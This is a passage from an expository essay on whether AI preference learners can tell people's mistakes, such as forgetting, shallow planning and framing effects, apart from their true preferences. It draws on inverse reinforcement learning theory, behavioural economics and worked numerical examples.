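Without any known rewards, a learner that starts by assuming nearly perfect planning can explain the original 35% more easily by inferring that the diner prefers B, so nothing leads it to discover the forgetting. The assumption therefore helps least with the large, regular mistakes that the method is supposed to find.

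In simulations, learning how the person planned could lead to better estimates of their rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact planner worsened the estimates more than learning the bias improved them. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases. Jarrett and colleagues add that a learned planner of this kind is hard to interpret, so even a successful one may not show which mistakes a person makes.

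### Predicting choices without explaining them

With enough data, a flexible model can predict people's choices very well. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on a very large collection of choices between gambles. They gradually relaxed the assumptions of existing theories to see which changes improved the predictions. In the best account, how people weigh payoffs and probabilities can depend on the gambles they are choosing between.

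Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), covers much more than gambling. The researchers further trained an existing language model on written records of many psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it still worked when the experiments were changed in some ways.

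Critics doubt that Centaur makes these predictions by reasoning as people do. Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall far longer strings of digits than people can. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the original questions with an instruction to pick a particular option, and Centaur often gave the correct answer to the original question instead. If a model can predict people's choices without having their memory limits, its success is poor evidence about how those limits affect choices.

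Predicting people's choices perfectly would not show what they want. A model could predict the forgetful diner's visits exactly without showing whether forgetting or taste explains them. The two explanations imply different choices only after a reminder, when a diner who prefers A would choose A 88% of the time and one who prefers B would still choose A 35% of the time. A model trained on choices with and without reminders could learn this difference, but someone would still have to decide that the choice after a reminder is the better guide to what the diner wants.

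A network can also predict people's caution about gambles without learning whether it comes from a dislike of risk or from imprecise impressions of the amounts. People would want an adviser to respect a dislike of risk, but they might want the adviser to correct a misjudgment of the amounts.

Training directly on human data is not always the best way to predict that data, either. In research on object recognition that Icard describes, Yamins and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to classify images. The networks that did this well also predicted activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, and did so better than networks trained on the brain activity itself. This worked only when the networks had a layered structure similar to that of the visual system. In this case, knowing the goal and the limits gave better predictions than fitting the data directly, but object recognition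 has a fairly clear goal, whereas a preference learner is trying to find out what the goal is.

### What language models assume about people

A language model that gives advice has to infer what a person wants from what they say and do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared several models' predictions with a large set of real choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than people did, and they showed the same bias when asked to simulate a person's choices.

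An assistant with this assumption might not ask whether someone who keeps going to restaurant B has forgotten A. The study tested models from 2024, so newer ones may predict choices more accurately. But better predictions would not be enough, for the same reason they are not enough in Centaur's case.

Liu and colleagues also found that models and people drew very similar conclusions from someone else's choices. People, too, tend to assume that others choose rationally. Training a model to agree with human judgements about what someone wants could therefore strengthen that assumption in the model. The similarity between models' and people's conclusions also adds to the doubts about using human judges to test a preference learner, as Evans and colleagues did in their restaurant study.

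## The view that no settled preference lies behind the mistake

Every method for correcting mistakes assumes that the person has a preference they would act on if they remembered more or thought longer. In the example of the forgotten restaurant, this is the choice the diner would make after a reminder. Some economists and psychologists doubt that such a preference always exists, which is a stronger claim than that it exists but can't be inferred from choices.

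In a well-known example, a diner in a cafeteria can have cream cake or fruit, and tends to take whichever comes first in the line. Today the cake comes first, so the diner takes it.

Suppose that over many lunches, the diner takes the cake 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when the fruit does. A softmax learner with α = 2 could explain this by adding a bonus for coming first. If it assumes that both foods get the same bonus, it infers that the bonus is 0.45 and that the diner prefers the cake by 0.25. If it assumes that only the cake gets a bonus, it infers the preference from the choices made when the fruit comes first, and concludes that the diner prefers the fruit by 0.20. Critics doubt that the diner has a settled preference that would make either answer correct.

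### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They argue that this "preference purification" treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell passes on bad information, miscalculates and gives in to temptation, while the agent inside always knows what it wants. Psychologists have studied these faults in detail, but the economists don't explain psychologically how the inner agent forms its preferences.

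Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Infante and colleagues argue against treating the deliberate kind as the inner agent. They say that it evolved later and mainly supports automatic thinking, and that it may not be able to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has the diner's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some rule turned these facts into a single ranking, he could apply it, but they know of no argument that such a rule must exist. If there is no such rule and his reasoning leaves open which food is better, he still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and taking it breaks no principle of sound reasoning.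 More memory and thought would then not change the effect of position.

If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. We would learn nothing about the diner from it, because the diner has never made up such a ranking.

We therefore can't tell whether the diner's mistake is taking the cake when it comes first or taking the fruit when it comes first. The same problem arises in an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

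The diner example shows that purification can fail, but not that it always does. If the diner has diabetes and cares far more about their health than about dessert, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was, and choosing the cake would be a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that households make mistakes when they choose an expensive energy tariff over a cheaper one for the same supply. The tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone feels about them, but there is no similar way to rank cake and fruit.

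Defenders of purification also dispute that they need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that the approach can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on an idealised process of reasoning. This avoids the implausible psychology. But if the diner's attitudes would fit together equally well whichever food they ranked first, we can't tell from coherence alone which one they prefer. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of purification, also denies that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’*, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

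Infante and colleagues do not object to every use of corrected preferences. Suppose a doctor treating an unconscious patient has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model and use it to choose a treatment, without claiming to have uncovered what the patient wanted all along. They call this adjustment regularisation. Similarly, a learner could use either of its estimates of the cafeteria diner's preferences as a simplification, but it would have no grounds for telling the diner that they had chosen wrongly.

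### Preferences formed on demand

Psychologists have a more direct reason to doubt that people have a settled ranking of their options. In research that Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference*, people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them.

In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. A learner would infer that these people preferred the safer bet if it saw only their choices, and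 the riskier bet if it saw only their prices.

Slovic thinks preferences reverse because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money in a bet, while choosing between bets draws attention to the probabilities. As this predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of cash.

The economists Grether and Plott suspected that careless participants or poor incentives had caused the reversals. They designed an experiment to rule out such explanations, and the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. These people may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may just have learned to give consistent answers to avoid the penalties.

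Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already have. He cites a comparison of survey designers to architects, who help build a set of values, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one. If this is right, a preference learner that asks the diner to compare cake and fruit may help create the preference it records.

Slovic applies this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes and surgical treatments. Lunch is minor, simple and familiar. Someone who has eaten in the same cafeteria for years may know how much they like cake and still take whichever food comes first, because they like cake and the other food about equally. The evidence for constructed preferences therefore gives more reason to distrust a learner's conclusions about someone's first house than about their usual dessert.

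### Counting only misunderstandings as mistakes

The economist Douglas Bernheim agrees that people often construct their preferences, but still thinks that some choices are mistakes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), which builds on his earlier work with Antonio Rangel, he counts a choice as mistaken only if it meets two conditions. First, the person misunderstood their options or what the options would lead to, despite having the information to get this right, which Bernheim calls characterisation failure. Second, they would have chosen another available option had they understood.

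Suppose the diner has forgotten that the cafeteria sells fruit further along the line, and takes the cake. If a reminder would have led them to take the fruit, the cake was a mistake. If they would have taken the cake anyway, forgetting the fruit did not make their choice a mistake. Now suppose they remembered the fruit, knew what it was like, and took the cake because it looked good at the front of the line. By this criterion they made no mistake, because they had not forgotten or misunderstood anything.

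The criterion doesn't assume an inner rational agent, because it compares two choices by the same ordinary diner, one made with a wrong idea of what is available and one with the right idea. It also avoids circularity, because it doesn't define mistakes and true preferences in terms of each other.

A learner can look for evidence of misunderstanding by asking the diner at the till what else was available, or by checking whether people who choose from long lists look at the lower items and can recall them. What people say afterwards also helps. "I forgot there was fruit, or I would have had it" identifies the mistake, while "I wish I'd had the fruit" may only express a change of mind. Someone who hears at four o'clock that they missed a three o'clock dentist's appointment will often say they would have gone if they had remembered. A diner who hears that they took the cake because it came first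 might not care.

Bernheim applies the test strictly. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated purchases made when the tag left out the tax as mistakes. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Tags that included the tax may have changed how shoppers felt about the purchase, for instance by making them think about giving money to the government. To show that the purchases were mistakes, the researchers would have needed evidence that shoppers failed to consider the tax when they chose.

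The boundary is less clear when someone knows a fact but doesn't think of it. Bernheim's clearest example of a mistake is an American in London who looks left, sees no traffic, and steps in front of a bus. He would accept "I just wasn't thinking about consequences" as evidence of a misunderstanding, even though the visitor knew which side the British drive on. By that standard, a diner who is trying to lose weight but took the cake without thinking might also have made a mistake. Whether the cake's position misled the diner or only tempted them then depends on what they were thinking, which the record of lunches doesn't show.

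Even after an analyst removes the mistakes, a person's remaining choices may be inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is to rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes this as defining welfare in terms of choice, without looking for hidden objectives behind it. The rule leaves cake and fruit unranked for the cafeteria diner. If the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, then under the rule the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

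Infante and colleagues call this rule "rather unhelpful" on its own, because it gives no answer where people's choices conflict. A preference learner would also need to adjust it, because someone who picks at random one day in a hundred will eventually choose everything, and the word "never" would then leave all their options unranked. The learner could instead compare frequencies, and rank the fruit above the cake only if the diner takes the fruit more often in both positions. It would still not rank the two foods for this diner, so a service using it would have no reason to steer the diner towards either one.

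### Replacing preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws the more radical conclusion that AI systems should not generally aim to satisfy preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another, without giving the reasons. People form preferences from reasons and values, such as health, beauty or honesty, and a system that doesn't model these will have trouble predicting what someone would want in a new situation.

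They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The diner first evaluates each food separately on each value, so the cake may win on pleasure and the fruit on health. The diner then weighs the values against each other, in a way that can depend on the context, and finally chooses. The weighing may produce no ranking, in which case neither food is better, but they aren't equally good either. A single utility number for each food can't represent this.

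In this model, the cake's position could affect the diner at any stage. If the diner doesn't notice the fruit, they never evaluate it, and a reminder would help. If they notice both but give pleasure more weight because the cake is in front of them, a learner can report how the weighting changes without deciding which weighting is correct.

For an AI system that helps someone across many parts of life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. In the cafeteria, people might agree that an assistant should mention food the diner has overlooked, answer questions honestly and not rearrange the counter to increase sales. The assistant could follow all three rules without knowing whether the diner prefers cake.

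It would still need to model the diner's limits, though. To mention what the diner has overlooked, it has to estimate what they remember, and to be useful it has to work out what they are trying to do. Changing the target therefore leaves the problem of inferring goals from imperfect behaviour and adds the problem of getting people to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one thesis.

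They still think that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. They also recommend resource-rational models, partly because these link preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". This is close to the idea that Infante and colleagues reject. The two positions can be compatible if the model corrects only failures to pursue what a person already values, such as miscounting the steps in a plan, and doesn't change how the person weighs one value against another.

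### Which limits the objection applies to

The objection is weak against correcting for forgotten options and facts. The person who forgot restaurant A or their password was missing a specific option or fact, and will usually say so when reminded. The objection is also weak against correcting for shallow planning when the person already accepts a way of scoring the outcomes. A player who collects the nearest gem and runs into a dead end wanted more gems, and can see the mistake when shown a longer path.

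Planning further ahead does not always settle a choice, however. If the school leaver who took the job cares only about pay, looking at a second year shows that the apprenticeship is better. But looking ahead may also raise considerations that the school leaver has never weighed against money, such as living far from family. More thought would then lead them to form a preference, and a learner that simulated that thought would have to guess what the preference would be.

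Memory cues can cause both kinds of problem. Someone may make a factual error by ordering a winter coat on a cold day because they have forgotten how rarely they will need it. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. They knew what an apple and a Mars bar were like, so their hunger probably changed how much they cared about each snack's qualities. Infante and colleagues see no basis for saying at which time of day the workers chose correctly.

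Imprecise impressions of amounts are the hardest case. In Khaw, Li and Woodford's model, someone may choose a sure $10 over a coin flip for $22 because the prize doesn't seem large enough, even though they could repeat both figures correctly. Infante and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. Someone told that an outcome has a 1% chance will say 1% when asked, even if they choose as though it were more likely, so their choice is poor evidence that they hold a false belief. Khaw and colleagues trace the caution to a cognitive limit, but a person who has seen that the flip pays $11 on average and still wants the $10 has not obviously made a mistake.

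## Whether choices alone can separate mistakes from preferences

The diner who often forgets restaurant A eats there on about 35% of evenings (0.4 × 0.88 = 0.352). An observer who sees only the visits knows neither the recall rate for A, written r below, nor how much the diner values each restaurant. If the observer assumes softmax with α = 2, A's share of visits is r times the softmax probability of choosing A over B. Solving for the utility gap gives

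U(A) − U(B) = ½ · ln( 0.352 / (r − 0.352) )

For every recall rate above 0.352, some gap fits the record exactly:

| Recall rate for A | Utility gap that fits the visits |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | +1.9 |
| 0.40 | +1.0 |
| 0.50 | +0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | −0.2 |
| 1.00 | −0.3 |

Given these visits, the diner must prefer A if they remember it less than about 70% of the time, and B if they remember it more often. Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine which they prefer, so the preference is not identifiable from the visits.

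Suppose a learner starts with even odds between the second row of the table and the last. After 1,000 evenings the odds are still even, because both rows give the same probability of a visit to A each evening. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if two possible worlds produce the same record but require different actions, any procedure that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The procedure has the same input in both worlds, so its chance of choosing each action is also the same, and it can't be right more than half the time in both.

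Both rows are equally good for predicting visits. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this is true of any two theories with identical predictions. But a service that recommends restaurants needs to know which row is true.

### What a reminder adds

Suppose a friend reminds the diner about A every evening, and A's share of visits rises to 88%. If the reminder always works, the recall rate on these evenings is 1, so the softmax formula gives a gap of +1. Dividing A's share without reminders, 0.352, by 0.88 gives the usual recall rate, 0.40, so the two shares together determine both the gap and the recall rate.

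This calculation assumes that the reminder changes what the diner remembers but not what they want. A reminder can also work as an advertisement. Suppose the diner never forgets A and prefers B by 0.3. If the friend's message makes A seem 1.3 more appealing, A's share still rises from 35% to 88%. A reminder trial with real people has to rule this out.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves related results about people who misjudge how their choices turned out. Suppose 40% of a restaurant's meals are good, but a diner mistakes half of the bad meals for good ones. The diner then thinks 70% of the meals are good. This diner will behave exactly like someone who judges meals accurately at a restaurant where 70% really are good, so an observer who sees only the visits can never tell the two diners apart.

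The observer could arrange a run of bad meals to detect confirmation bias, which makes a diner discount bad meals more heavily the more they expect good ones. If an accurate diner and a biased one both start out confident in the restaurant, the accurate one eventually leaves and the biased one keeps coming back. But this test can fail for a bias that does not depend on expectations. A diner who overlooks some good meals but always notices bad ones would respond to the bad run just as an accurate diner does.

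### Any reward can fit any behaviour

A learner with a record of every possible situation, reminders included, would still have a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's memory, planning depth and biases. If π is the person's complete behaviour, then

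p(R) = π

The learner observes the behaviour π and tries to infer the reward function R without knowing the planner p, which maps R to π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Four explanations fit the diner who goes to A on 35% of evenings without a reminder and 88% with one, and the reminder rules out none of them. The diner may value A more and often forget it. They may instead value B more, often forget A, and have a planner that favours whichever remembered restaurant they like less. This reverses both the reward and the planner of the first explanation, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. The diner may also care about neither restaurant and follow a fixed habit that happens to produce these percentages.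 Or they may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do each evening.

A poker example in the paper shows that ordinary behaviour can also fit opposite goals. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She can fold, or she can call by matching his bet, in which case the better hand wins. She calls, which fits either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that Bob probably doesn't have the pair. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he does have it.

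Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say that economics and machine learning share the problem that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even a learner that knows the person follows softmax can determine the reward only up to a quantity that depends on the person's situation. For example, the person would act the same way if they gained a bonus on entering a neighbourhood and lost it on leaving, after allowing for discounting. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can remove some ambiguities, but adding environments can't remove the one that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a different planner can explain the behaviour in every environment.

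Acting without knowing the reward can lead to large losses. Suppose a service chooses between restaurants A and B for a diner each evening, and the diner might value either one by up to 2 more than the other. Always choosing A risks a loss of 2 per evening, while tossing a coin risks an average loss of 1. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss than the coin. In general, for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible.

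### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

On its own, the theorem is unsurprising, because a learner that will accept any planner cannot rule out any reward. When many theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might expect the same preference to eliminate the perverse diner and the diner who wants only to do what they do, since both seem contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the diner does is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit the diner's behaviour can also reproduce it, with only a few more instructions to run the planner on the reward. No explanation that fits can therefore be much shorter than a million bits.

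The empty explanations come close to this minimum. A programmer can build the planner that ignores rewards by taking the program for the behaviour and adding an instruction to run it whatever the reward is. This might add 100 bits. Reversing a sensible explanation takes only two changes of sign, so the explanation and its reverse are about equally complex.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation, the one people would accept as a fair account of the diner's wants and mistakes, is considerably longer than the minimum. It has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A full explanation would have to give the size of this effect for every product and person. If these details take another 1,000 bits, and each extra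 bit halves an explanation's probability, the planner that ignores rewards becomes 2^900 times as likely as the sensible explanation.

This last step is a conjecture. A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified. The referee also said that the supposedly small additions to program length might be large, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The final version still supports the conjecture only with informal arguments. One is that nobody has yet found a simple method for separating people's values from their mistakes.

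Suppose the conjecture is false, and the shortest program for the diner's behaviour runs a forgetful planner on the diner's utilities. This could well be true of a simulated diner, since such a program produced the behaviour. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as possible, but its rivals would be only slightly longer. A difference of 20 bits would make the sensible explanation about a million times as likely as its reverse. However, a difference that small could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the largest value than for finding the smallest. Simplicity would then give the right answer only because of the choice of language, which has nothing to do with the diner.

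A programmer could also design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary programming languages. A language with a built-in command for "forgot what they wanted" might favour the sensible explanation, but its designer would have decided what counts as a mistake.

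Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as any program that produces the same behaviour. Penalising only complex planners favours the rational diner who wants to do exactly what they do, and penalising only complex rewards favours the diner who wants nothing.

The argument therefore succeeds against a learner that considers every possible planner and chooses among them by simplicity. It is weaker against a learner that considers only diners who choose by softmax among the restaurants they remember. That assumption excludes the perverse diner and the empty explanations, and leaves only the recall rate to learn, which a reminder can reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will suffice. They call these assumptions normative because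 they concern what counts as rational and no observation of behaviour can establish them.

### A complete record of behaviour

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is far from solved.

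Researchers normally choose the model that predicts most accurately, but the most accurate model of a person reproduces their mistakes too. To help the diner choose better than they would alone, a system has to know which parts of their behaviour to disregard. The table lists what the diner does with a reminder, with an advertisement and after a bad day at work, but not which of these choices to trust. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

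He also doubts that scientists will find the missing standard. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they say what they want.

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and models such as Centaur have since moved in that direction, but this progress does not answer his question. However, the table would also include the diner's explanation for going to B, and "I forgot about A" is useful evidence if the learner has reason to believe it. His argument therefore shows that a learner needs a reason to trust some responses over others, but does not rule out such a reason.

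Christiano accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and later evidence supports it. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as time, distance and safety. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano expects the approach to fail for designing a city or running a company, where it is much harder to say what a good decision would have been.

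### Learning from uncertain decisions

Under suitable assumptions, a learner can recover preferences even from someone who regularly makes flawed decisions. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that a patient is having one. Treating a patient who is not having a heart attack incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is having one incurs a loss of 1 − c. The average loss is (1 − q) · c for treating and q · (1 − c) for not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is greater than c.

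An observer who knows q for each patient can therefore find c from the point where the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor treats every patient above 12% and none below 8%, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The doctor must regard a missed heart attack as between about 7 and 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Doubtful cases are what make this possible. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their values, and no number of decisions would reveal c. To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

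m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how many patients have probabilities close to c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it takes about 740.

The same method works for a doctor with a known limit. Suppose a patient's full records imply a 40% chance of a heart attack, but the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, which imply 10%, and sends the patient home. An observer who assumes the doctor used the full records concludes that c is above 0.40, which would mean the doctor is not very worried about missing heart attacks. If the observer knows what the doctor looked at, the decision shows only that c is above 0.10. The number of decisions needed follows the same formula, as long as the observer uses the probabilities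 implied by what the doctor looked at.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that an observer can sometimes find c without knowing which information the doctor ignores, provided the observer has a list of possibilities that includes the right one. This takes more data, because halving the error can require four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The result also requires a smoothness condition. Roughly, if a doctor with a different limit could make exactly the same decisions, that must remain true when the doctor's values change slightly. In some cases where the condition fails, the observer can't find c.

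These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Laidlaw and Russell exclude most of the planners it allows. They assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out a doctor who wants patients to die. They also assume that the doctor makes the best use of whatever information they consider, and that the observer knows how likely each patient is to be ill, which they acknowledge is rare in practice. Their doctor also ignores the same information every time, so the results don't cover someone who, like the diner, forgets only on some days.

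### Learning from someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet discovered what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who improves with experience. They define a person's regret as the total reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. In their first model, the person's average regret per choice falls towards zero.

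An observer of such a person can find the best option by assuming it is the one the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the person did. The same approach works when the best action depends on the situation, if the observer remembers the person's last choice in each situation.

Nothing else about the person's preferences is guaranteed to be recoverable. Suppose someone chooses restaurant A every night and never tries B or C. Their regret is zero whether they like all three equally or like only A. Any estimate of the rewards must be far from the truth in at least one of these cases, however long the observer watches. If A closes, the observer has no basis for recommending B over C. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) finds a similar limit for AI systems that choose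 optimally, since an observer who sees their behaviour in one setting can only partly predict what they would do in another.

In the second model, the person chooses by softmax, and their estimates of the rewards approach the truth over time. The observer can again infer how strong each preference is from how often the person chooses worse options. If someone eventually goes to A, B and C on 70%, 20% and 10% of evenings, and α is 1, they prefer A to B by 1.25 and B to C by 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that preferences estimated this way become accurate as the observer sees more choices, provided the person keeps choosing every option often enough.

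Both models assume that mistakes due to ignorance eventually disappear, but the forgetful diner still loses as much in the tenth year as in the first, an average of 0.65 per evening compared with going to A every evening. An observer who copied the diner's latest choice would repeat the mistakes that forgetting causes, and the softmax formula would still rank B first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that their softmax model doesn't capture bounded rationality, and they leave models that do to future work.

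### Assumptions that could settle the question

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists three things that can separate worlds with identical records: reliable statements from the person, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Researchers who infer preferences from flawed choices have used or proposed several assumptions of these kinds.

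One is that the observer knows the person's limits. The observer might measure the diner's recall rate separately, by asking on various days which restaurants come to mind. The measurement doesn't have to be precise, because any rate below 70% implies that the diner prefers A. But recall depends on the situation. If the diner remembers A 40% of the time when answering questions at home and 75% of the time when out looking for dinner, the observer will get the preference backwards.

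Another assumption is that a limit stays the same across tasks. Suppose the diner chooses between B and another restaurant, D, on other evenings, and forgets D exactly as often as A. If they go to D 75% of the time, their recall rate must be at least 0.75, so the original record implies that they prefer B to A. If they go to D only 50% of the time, the recall rate could be anything from 0.50 to 1, and the preference between A and B remains open. Each added restaurant provides more data but also introduces another unknown utility, so assuming a shared limit narrows the range of possible recall rates but may not settle which restaurant the diner prefers. It would settle the question if the observer already knew how much the diner liked D. The assumption fails if D is harder to forget than A.

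The observer could instead rely on occasions when the person chooses well, such as the evenings with a reminder or a hand in which Alice can see Bob's cards. Calling when she knows she will win suggests that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this is how we would find out in practice, but point out that it relies on many normative assumptions about Alice. Choosing the right occasions also takes judgement, because more time and higher stakes don't always lead to better choices. Players of four-in-a-row did no better with more time, and larger amounts would not reduce the caution that comes from imprecise impressions of money.

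Finally, the observer could defer to the person's own later judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this judgement is unstable. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their values. Later judgements can also be mistaken, as when most students in the cold-water experiment said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort.

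These examples are about what is rational or how an experience felt. "Did you think of A tonight?" is a narrower question, and the answer can be more informative than any number of visits. Suppose an observer thinks a diner is equally likely to be someone who prefers A but remembers it only 40% of the time or someone who prefers B and never forgets A. After an evening at B, the diner says they forgot about A. If people who forgot always say so, and people who remembered claim to have forgotten 10% of the time, the answer moves the odds to about 9 to 1 in favour of forgetting. If people who remembered would use forgetting as an excuse half the time, perhaps because the person asking had recommended A, the odds move to less than 2 to 1.

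## Experiments that separate forgetting and difficulty from taste

An experiment can change what people remember, or how hard a choice is to work out, while keeping the outcomes the same. If people then choose differently, taste alone can't explain their original choices. Most of these experiments concern impatience and dislike of risk, two traits that economists have long estimated from choices.

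### Forgetting mistaken for impatience

People often put off a worthwhile task until the deadline or miss it altogether. One common explanation is present bias, or giving extra weight to whatever happens immediately. *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2017) models people who may forget as well as procrastinate.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the two get confused. A customer has two days left to post a form for a $30 refund, which will arrive later. The effort of posting it varies from day to day and is equally likely to be as bad as losing any amount from $0 to $40. Let β be the weight the customer gives to everything after today, so that β = 1 means no present bias. The customer posts the form if today's effort c satisfies

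c < β · (30 − V)

where V is the average gain they expect from waiting. On the last day V is 0, so a customer with β = 1 posts the form 75% of the time, with an average gain of $15. On the day before, V is therefore 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, and the customer posts the form if the effort is below $18.75, which happens 47% of the time.

Now suppose this customer expects to remember the form on the last day but has only a 60% chance of doing so. If they haven't posted it by then, they post it that day 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.75). A learner that assumes perfect memory and looks only at the last day will infer that β is 0.6, because someone who remembered the form but gave the refund 60% of its weight would also post it 45% of the time.

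| Customer | Posts on first day | Posts on last day, if not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, remembers | 47% | 75% |
| Patient, may forget on last day | 47% | 45% |
| Present-biased (β = 0.6), remembers | 28% | 45% |

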